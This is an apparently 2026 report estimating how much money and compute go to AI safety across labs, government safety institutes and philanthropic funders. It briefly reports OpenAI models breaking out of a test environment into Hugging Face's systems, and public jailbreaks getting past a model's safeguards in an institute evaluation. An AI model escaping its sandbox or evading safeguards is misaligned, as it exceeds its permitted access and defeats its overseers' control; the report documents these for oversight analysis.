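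The New Yorker described the promised compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which helps show how people understood the promise. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At $2–3 an hour, renting 10,600 H100s for four years would cost $0.7–1.1 billion. Under the 5%-a-year reading, the promised compute would be worth less than $300 million.

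The same estimates give a rough idea of how much of the promised compute the team received. If it had 1–2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, it had 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 10–20% of the 10,600 promised. If the promise is read as 5% a year, the share would be 40–80%. Both ranges are too high if the New Yorker's sources meant 1–2% of OpenAI's chips rather than of its computing power, because the team's chips were mostly old and slow.

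OpenAI could now deliver the whole amount within days. Running 10,600 H100-equivalents for four years gives 42,400 chip-years, which 5.2 million H100-equivalents can deliver in three days. The company may already have met the narrowest version of the promise. If its compute grew smoothly between Epoch AI's estimates, it will have used about 4.3 million chip-years between July 2023 and the end of 2026. Safety work across the whole company would need only 1% of that to reach 42,400 chip-years, or 2% if the promised 20% is measured against the compute running at the end of 2023. So if all of OpenAI's safety teams together have had the same share that the Superalignment team complained about, the company could truthfully announce in July 2027 that it had kept its promise.

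### How much compute the frontier developers have

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute used by five frontier developers, including OpenAI. The estimates include rented compute and cover research, training and inference. Each estimate is the median of many simulations, and its range excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
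|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity the company disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
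| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Not broken down here |

The estimate of OpenAI's chip count is among the better supported. OpenAI said it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. A calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 chips estimated from spending and 384,000 from power.

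The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. For DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, the difficulty is estimating what share of the parent company's chips each uses. Google's finance chief said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using DeepMind's own models. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that between a third and four fifths of the chips Meta owns and has running go to its AI lab, and calls this estimate rough.

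The medians for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute evenly between inference and research, which put about 900,000 H100-equivalents into research and development. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training that year. These figures set an upper limit on how much compute safety research could have used, but they don't show how much it did use.

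### What companies disclose about safety

Anthropic gave the most direct figure in September 2026. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. The 6% doesn't count compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be smaller. If research and development used half of the total, safety's share would be about 3%.

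Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 (You). On the same assumption, about $300 million of that went to safety work. At the end of 2025, 6% of half of Anthropic's compute was about 36,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the 10,600 in the narrowest version of OpenAI's promise. Anthropic has grown a lot since then, so the number is probably higher now.

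All of this extrapolates from eight days in July. A large training run can fill many of a company's chips for weeks, so the safety share could vary widely from week to week. Anthropic also decided what to count as safety. It plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic published the figure just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to slow down together. It wants its competitors to report the same measures, partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

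In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed another 20% figure that is easy to confuse with its 2023 promise. After its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. This monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

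The monitoring overhead is compute used to run AI systems safely and doesn't directly support alignment research, but it could still exceed the amount originally promised. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute (a share chosen only for illustration), monitoring it would take another 2%. That is at least five times the amount shown in either of the first two rows of the earlier table for the end of 2026.

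Companies also publish information on how they divide resources among safety projects. In May 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap recorded that the company had moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the resources for another safety goal. Outsiders can learn from this that safety projects compete for resources, but not how many chips or people were involved.

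### Counting papers and people

Researchers without access to a company's compute records have tried counting its publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

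Finke's result for Anthropic is less reliable than it looks. A commenter pointed out that the study missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. The study also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

A bigger problem is that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, so their publications overstate the share of their work that is about safety. Leaving out the blog understates that share. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the study can't support a ranking of the three companies. Finke also warns that the study's connection to the quantity of interest is dubious.

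Counting staff avoids the publication problem. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Olson calls the estimate rough, and outsiders have to make such counts from job titles and team names. An engineer who spends half the week on product training and half on testing for deception could count as one safety researcher or none. Headcounts also leave out compute. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and they complained that they couldn't get the chips to do their work.

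None of these measures shows how much safety work would be enough. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) approaches that question with an economic model in which a company divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In the main version, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These percentages depend on Gan's assumption about how much safety research reduces risk. The rules Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. A company could therefore gain most of the modelled benefit without delaying its next model, but its customers would have less compute.

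### Safety work that also sells

The share of compute a company reports spending on safety depends heavily on what it counts, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. In 2023 OpenAI described this as one of its current techniques for aligning AI. The technique also makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers pay for, so a company could count the same training run as alignment or as product development.

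The research that OpenAI promised to fund has the same problem. The table lists three parts of the 2023 plan, then two kinds of work that Altman's broader 2024 wording would probably include.

| Work | Purpose in safety | Other use | Within the 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training misaligned models on purpose | Checking that tests can detect them | Very little | Yes |
| AI that helps people judge other AI's work | Supervising tasks too hard for people to check | Better training on hard tasks | Yes |
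| An automated alignment researcher | Doing alignment research at scale | Speeding up other AI research | Yes |
| Making ChatGPT safer | Preventing harm to users and misuse | A more reliable product | No, OpenAI called it additional |
| Monitoring AI agents | Catching dangerous actions | Avoiding costly incidents | Doubtful, since it is not research |

One way to decide what counts as alignment research is to ask whether a company would pay for the work even if it weren't worried about losing control of its models. OpenAI would certainly pay to make ChatGPT follow instructions, but probably not to train a deceptive model to see whether its tests could detect the deception. This criterion identifies the research that most needs a reserved budget, but it is too strict as a measure of safety, because commercially useful work can also reduce risk.

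In Gan's model, a company loses little by fixing safety's share of its compute before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. Work on OpenAI's automated researcher could advance both, since a system that can design alignment experiments could probably also help design a more powerful model.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check a company's figures. The company would log every computing job with details such as its purpose, user, model and chip-hours, then publish the totals, separating research that improves capabilities from other research. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel jobs.

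They think more thorough audits could limit the error to about 6% even then. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, which is their example. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, it is about twice Anthropic's estimated safety share, so the same audit couldn't reliably show whether a company had doubled its safety work or stopped it.

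## Government money for AI safety institutes

Outsiders can track public money more easily than a company's chips, because governments publish budgets. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test AI models and fund research on making them safer. Britain, Canada and the United States each publish a funding figure for their institute. The institutes' share of government AI spending ranges from 2% to almost 20%, depending mostly on what counts as AI spending.

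### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). For the financial year 2025/26 its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it £66 million, which was 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research and development budget.

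The government pledged another £240 million for AISI in its June 2025 Spending Review, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. By the end of October, less than five months later, DSIT (2025) had budgeted the whole sum, at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. None of the private pledges in Britain went from announcement to budget nearly as quickly. But £60 million is 9% less than AISI had the year before, and according to a footnote, the money is "to maintain current operations".

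DSIT says its budget figures are a guide and may not match the accounts, because it can move money between years and programmes. The four-year period only began in April 2026, so at an even pace AISI would have spent about £40 million of the £240 million, or 17%, by early December. There is better evidence of what the earlier money bought. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) credits AISI with more than 100 technical staff, tests of more than 30 models and access agreements with the major frontier developers.

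On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million" for AISI (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no timeframe for spending it. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) calculated that the package's listed items total £621 million, including £415 million for security. AISI's £120 million is 19% of that total. Most of the security money will pay for a biosecurity programme and cyber defences, which protect people from attacks that use AI but aren't evaluation or alignment research.

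By Budget day, four days later, the total had passed £700 million (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). It now included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is meant to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. AISI's share of the larger total is about 17%. If the new unit also counts as safety spending, the two together make up about 23%.

These percentages are high because ministers designed the package largely to address risks. For the years to 2030, the UK government also has its £2 billion for public compute and up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AISI's £240 million is 5.5% of these four amounts combined. Adding the October package to both AISI's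 amount and the total raises the share to about 7%. Both percentages are slightly too low if the research funder pays for some of the compute, because that money is then counted twice.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also gives grants to outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which the UK government launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and others added more.

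The first round supports about 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000 per project. The actual average is probably lower, because some of the money may have been for a second round, which Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported would follow later in the year.

OpenAI is now paying into a fund run by AISI, the institute that tests its models. Its contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget and goes to outside researchers, so it gives the company little influence over the tests. Such funding would be a bigger concern if AISI came to depend on it to pay its own staff.

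### Canada and the United States

Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The money was 2.1% of a C$2.4 billion AI package in that year's federal budget, according to BABL AI's *Canada Launches National AI Safety Institute to Address Risks and Build Trust*. The package also set aside C$2 billion for computing capacity, 40 times the institute's funding.

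More than half of the C$50 million soon became a commitment in the strict sense. A grant agreement listed by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada provides C$27 million for AI safety research until March 2029. Individual awards came more slowly. The first ten projects were to receive C$100,000 each, according to *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (Karadeglija, 2025). In July 2025 the institute signed a C$1 million partnership with AISI on alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. These awards total C$2 million, or 4% of the budget, after about 15% of the five years had passed. Because the total counts awards rather than payments and excludes the institute's running costs, it gives only a rough idea of how much the institute had spent.

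Canada's new national strategy, "AI for All", includes C$50 million to expand the institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. If all of that is new money, the total announced has doubled to C$100 million.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, describes $10 million of that as "allocated" to the Center.

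The original wording is weaker. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the law, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million to the Center. NIST could therefore give the Center less than $10 million and still follow the instruction.

The $10 million ceiling also doesn't seem to have changed since fiscal 2024, according to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post by Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. But NIST's total budget rose by $392 million, or 27%, in 2026.

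The $10 million also pays for work other than safety evaluation and alignment. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the Center, including spreading the use of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. Some of this work requires testing models, since comparing American and Chinese systems means evaluating both, but NIST doesn't mention alignment in any of the five areas.

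| Country and period | Safety institute | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT's research and development budget, £13.9 billion | 0.5% |
| Britain, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | Main public AI programmes, about £4.3 billion | 5.5% |
| Britain, October 2026 package | £120 million | Listed items, £621 million | 19% |
| Canada, 2024 package | C$50 million | C$2.4 billion | 2.1% |
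| United States, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | NIST's AI work, at least $55 million | at most 18% |

The American percentage is high only because it is a share of NIST's AI work, which is a small part of federal AI spending. The Canadian figure and the British 5.5% are the most comparable, since both are an institute's funding as a share of a broad programme that includes compute. The EU is harder to include because its AI Office evaluates models but also enforces the AI Act and promotes the use of AI in Europe, so its total budget would overstate safety spending.

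### What an evaluation team can do with the money

An evaluation team needs staff, access to models and some compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a technical employee costs £150,000 a year with overheads. AISI's first 100 technical employees would then cost £15 million, a quarter of its yearly budget, leaving the rest for other staff, contractors, grants and computing. If each employee cost $250,000, the American Center's $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. If the Canadian institute's C$27 million research agreement comes out of its original budget, it has about C$4.6 million a year left, so it mainly funds other people's research.

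Access to AI models costs almost nothing, but it depends on the developers' consent. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their public release, and Canada has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

Compute is the least visible part of the budget, because institutes get some of it in kind. An evaluator can run many tests on the developer's own servers. For other work, the British government promised AISI's researchers access to its public supercomputers, which now include Isambard-AI. A tenth of that machine (again only an illustration) would be about 540 H100-equivalents. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost $9.5 million a year, more than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget. But 540 is 1.5% of the roughly 36,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic may have been using for safety at the end of 2025.

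In November 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had given them before releasing it. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development. For hacking, they gave it practice challenges in breaking into insecure computer systems and compared its success rate with those of earlier models. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it should refuse, and in most cases these got past the model's built-in safeguards.

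The work required specialists in several fields and early access to the model, but far less compute than training it. It identified specific weaknesses for Anthropic to fix. Neither institute had the power to delay the release.

### Influence beyond the budget

Supporters of small institutes argue that governments listen to these institutes because few other public bodies know the models as well. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon, according to Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's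 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a deal on AI in 2027.

People outside AISI can also benefit from its tools and findings. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point. In March, a minister told Parliament that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities in companies' models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). AISI pays only to find these vulnerabilities, and if a company fixes one, everyone who uses the model benefits.

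Critics reply that advice has limits when companies are free to ignore it. The MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's analysis before release "did not prevent" the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers, but did not order them, to "not release the system" if they could not adequately control its risks (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

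Dodds's objection is mainly about powers, so a larger budget wouldn't resolve it. The letter to Burnham is good evidence that AISI can get a prime minister's attention, but it is too early to tell whether any developer will act differently as a result.

### Fixed budgets and faster models

The other criticism is that governments set budgets years ahead while the models keep changing. When Burnham's government disbanded DSIT in the summer of 2026, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that the new department would take 12 months to get going, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models" (Computer Weekly). At that rate, DSIT's October 2025 plan fixed AISI's budget for twelve generations, with £20 million per generation to cover every major developer as well as AISI's own research.

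Inflation of 2% a year would cut the value of £60 million by about 6% between the plan's first and last years. Over the same three years, the amount of AI compute sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold if it continued at its recent rate.

An evaluator's costs don't have to rise that fast, because testing a model takes far less compute than training it, and a team can reuse software such as Inspect. But the tests are getting more expensive. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* notes that in December 2025 AISI reported AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Examiners no longer learn much from a written exam that every new model passes. To find out whether a model can help a novice do dangerous laboratory work, they need volunteers, a laboratory and weeks of supervision, which more chips won't shorten.

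The October top-up shows that a government can revise a multi-year budget when it is worried enough. One announcement added a sum equal to half of AISI's four-year settlement, a year after DSIT had planned only to maintain current operations. But a team can't plan around such decisions. Specialists take months to recruit, and a manager who can count on only £60 million a year will be slow to offer permanent jobs that depend on extra money with no dates attached.

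## Grants for safety research and the overall share

In 2025 private donors gave AI safety about five times as much as the British, Canadian and American institutes had available. Most of the private money came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. The richest potential donor, the OpenAI Foundation, appears to have given safety research nothing that year, although it had just pledged $25 billion for health and for reducing the risks of AI.

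### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, made the pledge in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. It divided the pledge between curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. Beaty (2026) points out in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the Foundation set no time frame. The Foundation calls the sum a commitment, but it is a pledge because it has no deadline or named recipient.

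In March 2026 the Foundation's chair added a nearer-term target, writing in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that the Foundation expected to invest "at least $1 billion" over the next year in health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The non-profit's earlier grants were much smaller. Beaty puts them at $7.6 million in 2024, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives about $41 million for 2025, nearly all of it for community groups.

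Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) added up the Foundation's announcements in June, and more followed in the autumn:

| Programme | Announced | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Community groups, first fund | December 2025 and June 2026 | 50 |
| Alzheimer's and other diseases | April 2026 | 100 |
| Jobs and the economy | May 2026 | 250 |
| AI resilience | June 2026 | over 130 |
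| Public health data | September 2026 | over 125 |
| Community groups, second fund | October 2026 | 50 |

OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that the first community fund awarded all its money within about nine months of opening. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces the 163 groups that will share the second fund. The $250 million for jobs is less settled, because Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, describe it as an initial sum for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work.

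In early December, a spokesperson said the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Approvals therefore reached the Foundation's March target more than three months early. Measured by money paid out, the conversion rate is perhaps 30–60%, depending on what "several" means.

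Progress on the $25 billion is much slower. About $60 million of the approvals went to community groups, which that pledge doesn't cover, and up to $250 million may be for jobs. The remaining $690–940 million is 3–4% of the pledge, thirteen months after the Foundation made it.

Critics say the Foundation should give far more. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. That rule doesn't apply to the Foundation, but 5% of its $167 billion stake would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation's best defence is that nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, which it can't quickly turn into cash. It also had hardly any staff when it set the target, and in June it was still looking for an executive director.

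### What reached research on model safety

The AI resilience programme is the only one of these that funds research on the safety of AI models. Zaremba, who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on young people. Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive or name any recipients. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes individual projects, such as open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs a new drug.

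If the four areas got equal amounts, model safety received about $33 million, or 5% of the roughly $665 million the OpenAI Foundation has announced since March, compared with 34% for health and 38% for jobs. The true figure could be much higher, because the announcements don't account for about $335 million of the approved $1 billion, and some of that may have gone to model safety. It could also be lower, because the model safety programme may have started later than the Foundation's work on health, as suggested by an undated job notice, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, which advertises for a "founding grantmaker".

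Even a small part of the $25 billion would matter in this field. Suppose the Foundation paid out the full amount over ten years, with half going to AI resilience and a quarter of that half to model safety. Model safety would then get about $310 million a year, nearly four times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

In September 2026, OpenAI itself, rather than the Foundation, announced another $1 billion, none of it for alignment research. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity models, with training and technical support, for people who protect essential services. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, the programme will cost the company less than $1 billion.

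### Coefficient Giving and the other funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its public lists show 226 grants for AI safety in 2025, worth about $400 million, an average of $1.8 million each. The lists leave out unpublished grants. They also include a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may have gone to risks other than AI.

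The table gives each funder's spending on AI safety, in millions of dollars. Most of the figures are estimates from websites, announcements and job advertisements.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Expected total for the year |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess based on its AI resilience grants |
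| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Partly unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | $30 million raised over three years |
| Four smaller funds | 9 | 33 | Plans and past payments |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | |

The 2026 total is more than three times the 2025 total, but it consists of expected giving, and some of the estimates are shaky. Coefficient Giving is expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety alone in 2026, as much as it gave to all its causes in 2025. Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, had directed about $177 million by June. Its full-year estimate doubles that amount, which assumes that its donors will give as much in the second half of the year.

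Some of the smaller funds pass on money from the larger ones, but the double counting is minor: removing all four smaller funds lowers the total by less than 2% in either year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million needs a larger correction, because it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as model safety. Replacing it with $33–130 million lowers the 2026 total to about $1.6 billion. If Coefficient Giving only repeats its 2025 total, Longview moves no more money after June and the others give about what they did last year, the 2026 total is about $0.7 billion.

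Stock-market listings of AI companies may bring more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have both listed. Anthropic listed in November. That projection covers all causes, but 1% of it would equal the total for AI safety in 2025 on Coefficient Giving's public lists.

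Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If AI shares fell sharply, groups like Redwood could lose funding just as companies were cutting their own safety budgets. The OpenAI Foundation raises a more direct conflict of interest, because it plans to pay for independent tests of AI models and all but one of its directors also vote on OpenAI's board.

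### Adding company spending

Besides grants and institutes, the total includes the safety work that developers pay for themselves. None of them publishes a yearly dollar figure for this work, so the estimate starts from their spending on compute. OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Anthropic spent about 42% as much. Together they spent about $7,900 for each H100-equivalent they were using at the end of the year. At that rate, the five frontier developers' compute cost about $48 billion. If all five used half of it for research and development, as OpenAI did, that half cost about $24 billion.

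For 2026, the estimate triples OpenAI's spending and quadruples Anthropic's, in line with Epoch AI's growth rates. It doubles the other three companies' spending, because capital expenditure at Google and Meta is roughly doubling. This brings research compute to about $64 billion.

The low case assumes that safety work gets 1% of research compute, and the high case uses the 6% that Anthropic reported for eight days in July. Six percent is probably too high for the group, since Anthropic has emphasized safety more than most of its competitors. One percent may be too low, because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had 1–2% of the whole company's compute, and OpenAI had other safety teams.

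Staff are a further cost. Based on Olson's transatlantic flight, the low case is 200 people at $500,000 each, and the high case is 500 people at $1 million each. The pay figures are only illustrative.

The low case also counts only half of the outside grants, because funders use "AI safety" to cover policy work and training courses as well as research. The institutes' budgets come to about $0.1 billion a year, counting only Britain, Canada and the United States. Gifts from companies to outside researchers, such as OpenAI's to Britain's Alignment Project, are too small to change the totals. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, lists 11 projects that together received just over $5 million.

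| $ billion | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grants | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Public institutes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Companies' compute for safety | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Companies' safety staff | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Share of the four largest cloud companies' capex | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
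| Compared with developers' research compute | 3% | 11% | 2% | 9% |

The four companies' capex was about $410 billion in 2025 and should be about $730 billion in 2026. Measuring safety's share against research compute instead of capex makes it 17 times as large in 2025 and 11 times as large in 2026. All the other assumptions together change it only four- or fivefold. Defensible estimates of safety's share of AI spending therefore range from 0.2% to 11%.

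The percentages in the research compute row overstate the share of research spending, because the numerator includes salaries and outside grants while the denominator includes only compute. In the capex row, foundations often award several years of funding at once but capex covers one year, so the grants look larger than they are. Neither row shows a clear trend from 2025 to 2026, because the uncertainty within each year is much larger than the difference between the two years.

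### Why a small share is weak evidence

All the outside grants for AI safety in 2025 would have covered about twelve hours of the four companies' capital spending. Campaigners for safety funding can fairly use this comparison to show that the industry could afford more, but it doesn't show how much more is needed.

Much of the capital spending pays for chips that run models for customers. When Microsoft opens another data centre to run a model it already offers, the model needs little new testing and hardly any new alignment research. Monitoring is the main exception, because its cost grows with every task an AI agent performs.

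Research spending is a better comparison because it produces the new abilities that evaluators have to test. The right share still depends on what safety work costs. A share of 2% could be plenty if most safety problems were as cheap to find as the flaws that the British and American institutes found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, but 10% might be too little if the important problems require repeatedly training large models.

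The relevant measure is how much the next dollar would achieve. Gan's economic model addresses this only for compute inside the companies. No such model exists for outside groups, but there is some evidence about what they run short of.

### People, money and compute

A shortage of experienced researchers seems to limit the large funders most. Suppose a safety researcher costs $400,000 a year with overheads. If outside grants rose from $545 million to $1.6 billion in a year, the increase would pay for about 2,600 more researchers, roughly a hundred times as many as the Superalignment team had when it closed. Universities and training programmes can't produce that many experienced people in a year, so some of the money would raise salaries, go unspent or fund weaker projects.

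The OpenAI Foundation's job notice also suggests a shortage of strong grant applicants. The person hired would have to identify "the organizations that should exist" and then find people to build them, which a funder with plenty of strong applicants wouldn't need to do.

Funders also have few staff to hand out the money. In mid-2026 Coefficient Giving had about 70 staff working on AI safety, Longview had 13 and the OpenAI Foundation had two. On the expected totals, each person at Coefficient Giving would handle about $14 million this year, and each person at Longview $27 million. One way to manage this is to make larger grants. The $36 million for Redwood equals about twenty of Coefficient Giving's average grants, and takes much less than twenty times the work to assess. But larger grants favour organisations that funders already know.

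Small and new projects have more reason to complain about money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, has warned of delays while it reorganises. Two new programmes for small applicants started in 2026, and one of them, Lightcone Commons, plans four rounds a year to shorten waits. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects to fund through its own research rather than applications, so a good researcher whom its staff have never heard of may still go unfunded.

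More money can also bring in more people. AI companies compete for the same researchers and can pay them in shares, so a non-profit with a larger budget could keep some who would otherwise leave. Adding people takes time, and it works better when engineers already have the skills than when the field has to train them.

A shortage of compute holds back some kinds of research but barely affects others. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits are for the company's training service, but at $2 per GPU-hour the same sum would rent eight H100s for about four months, enough for many experiments on small models.

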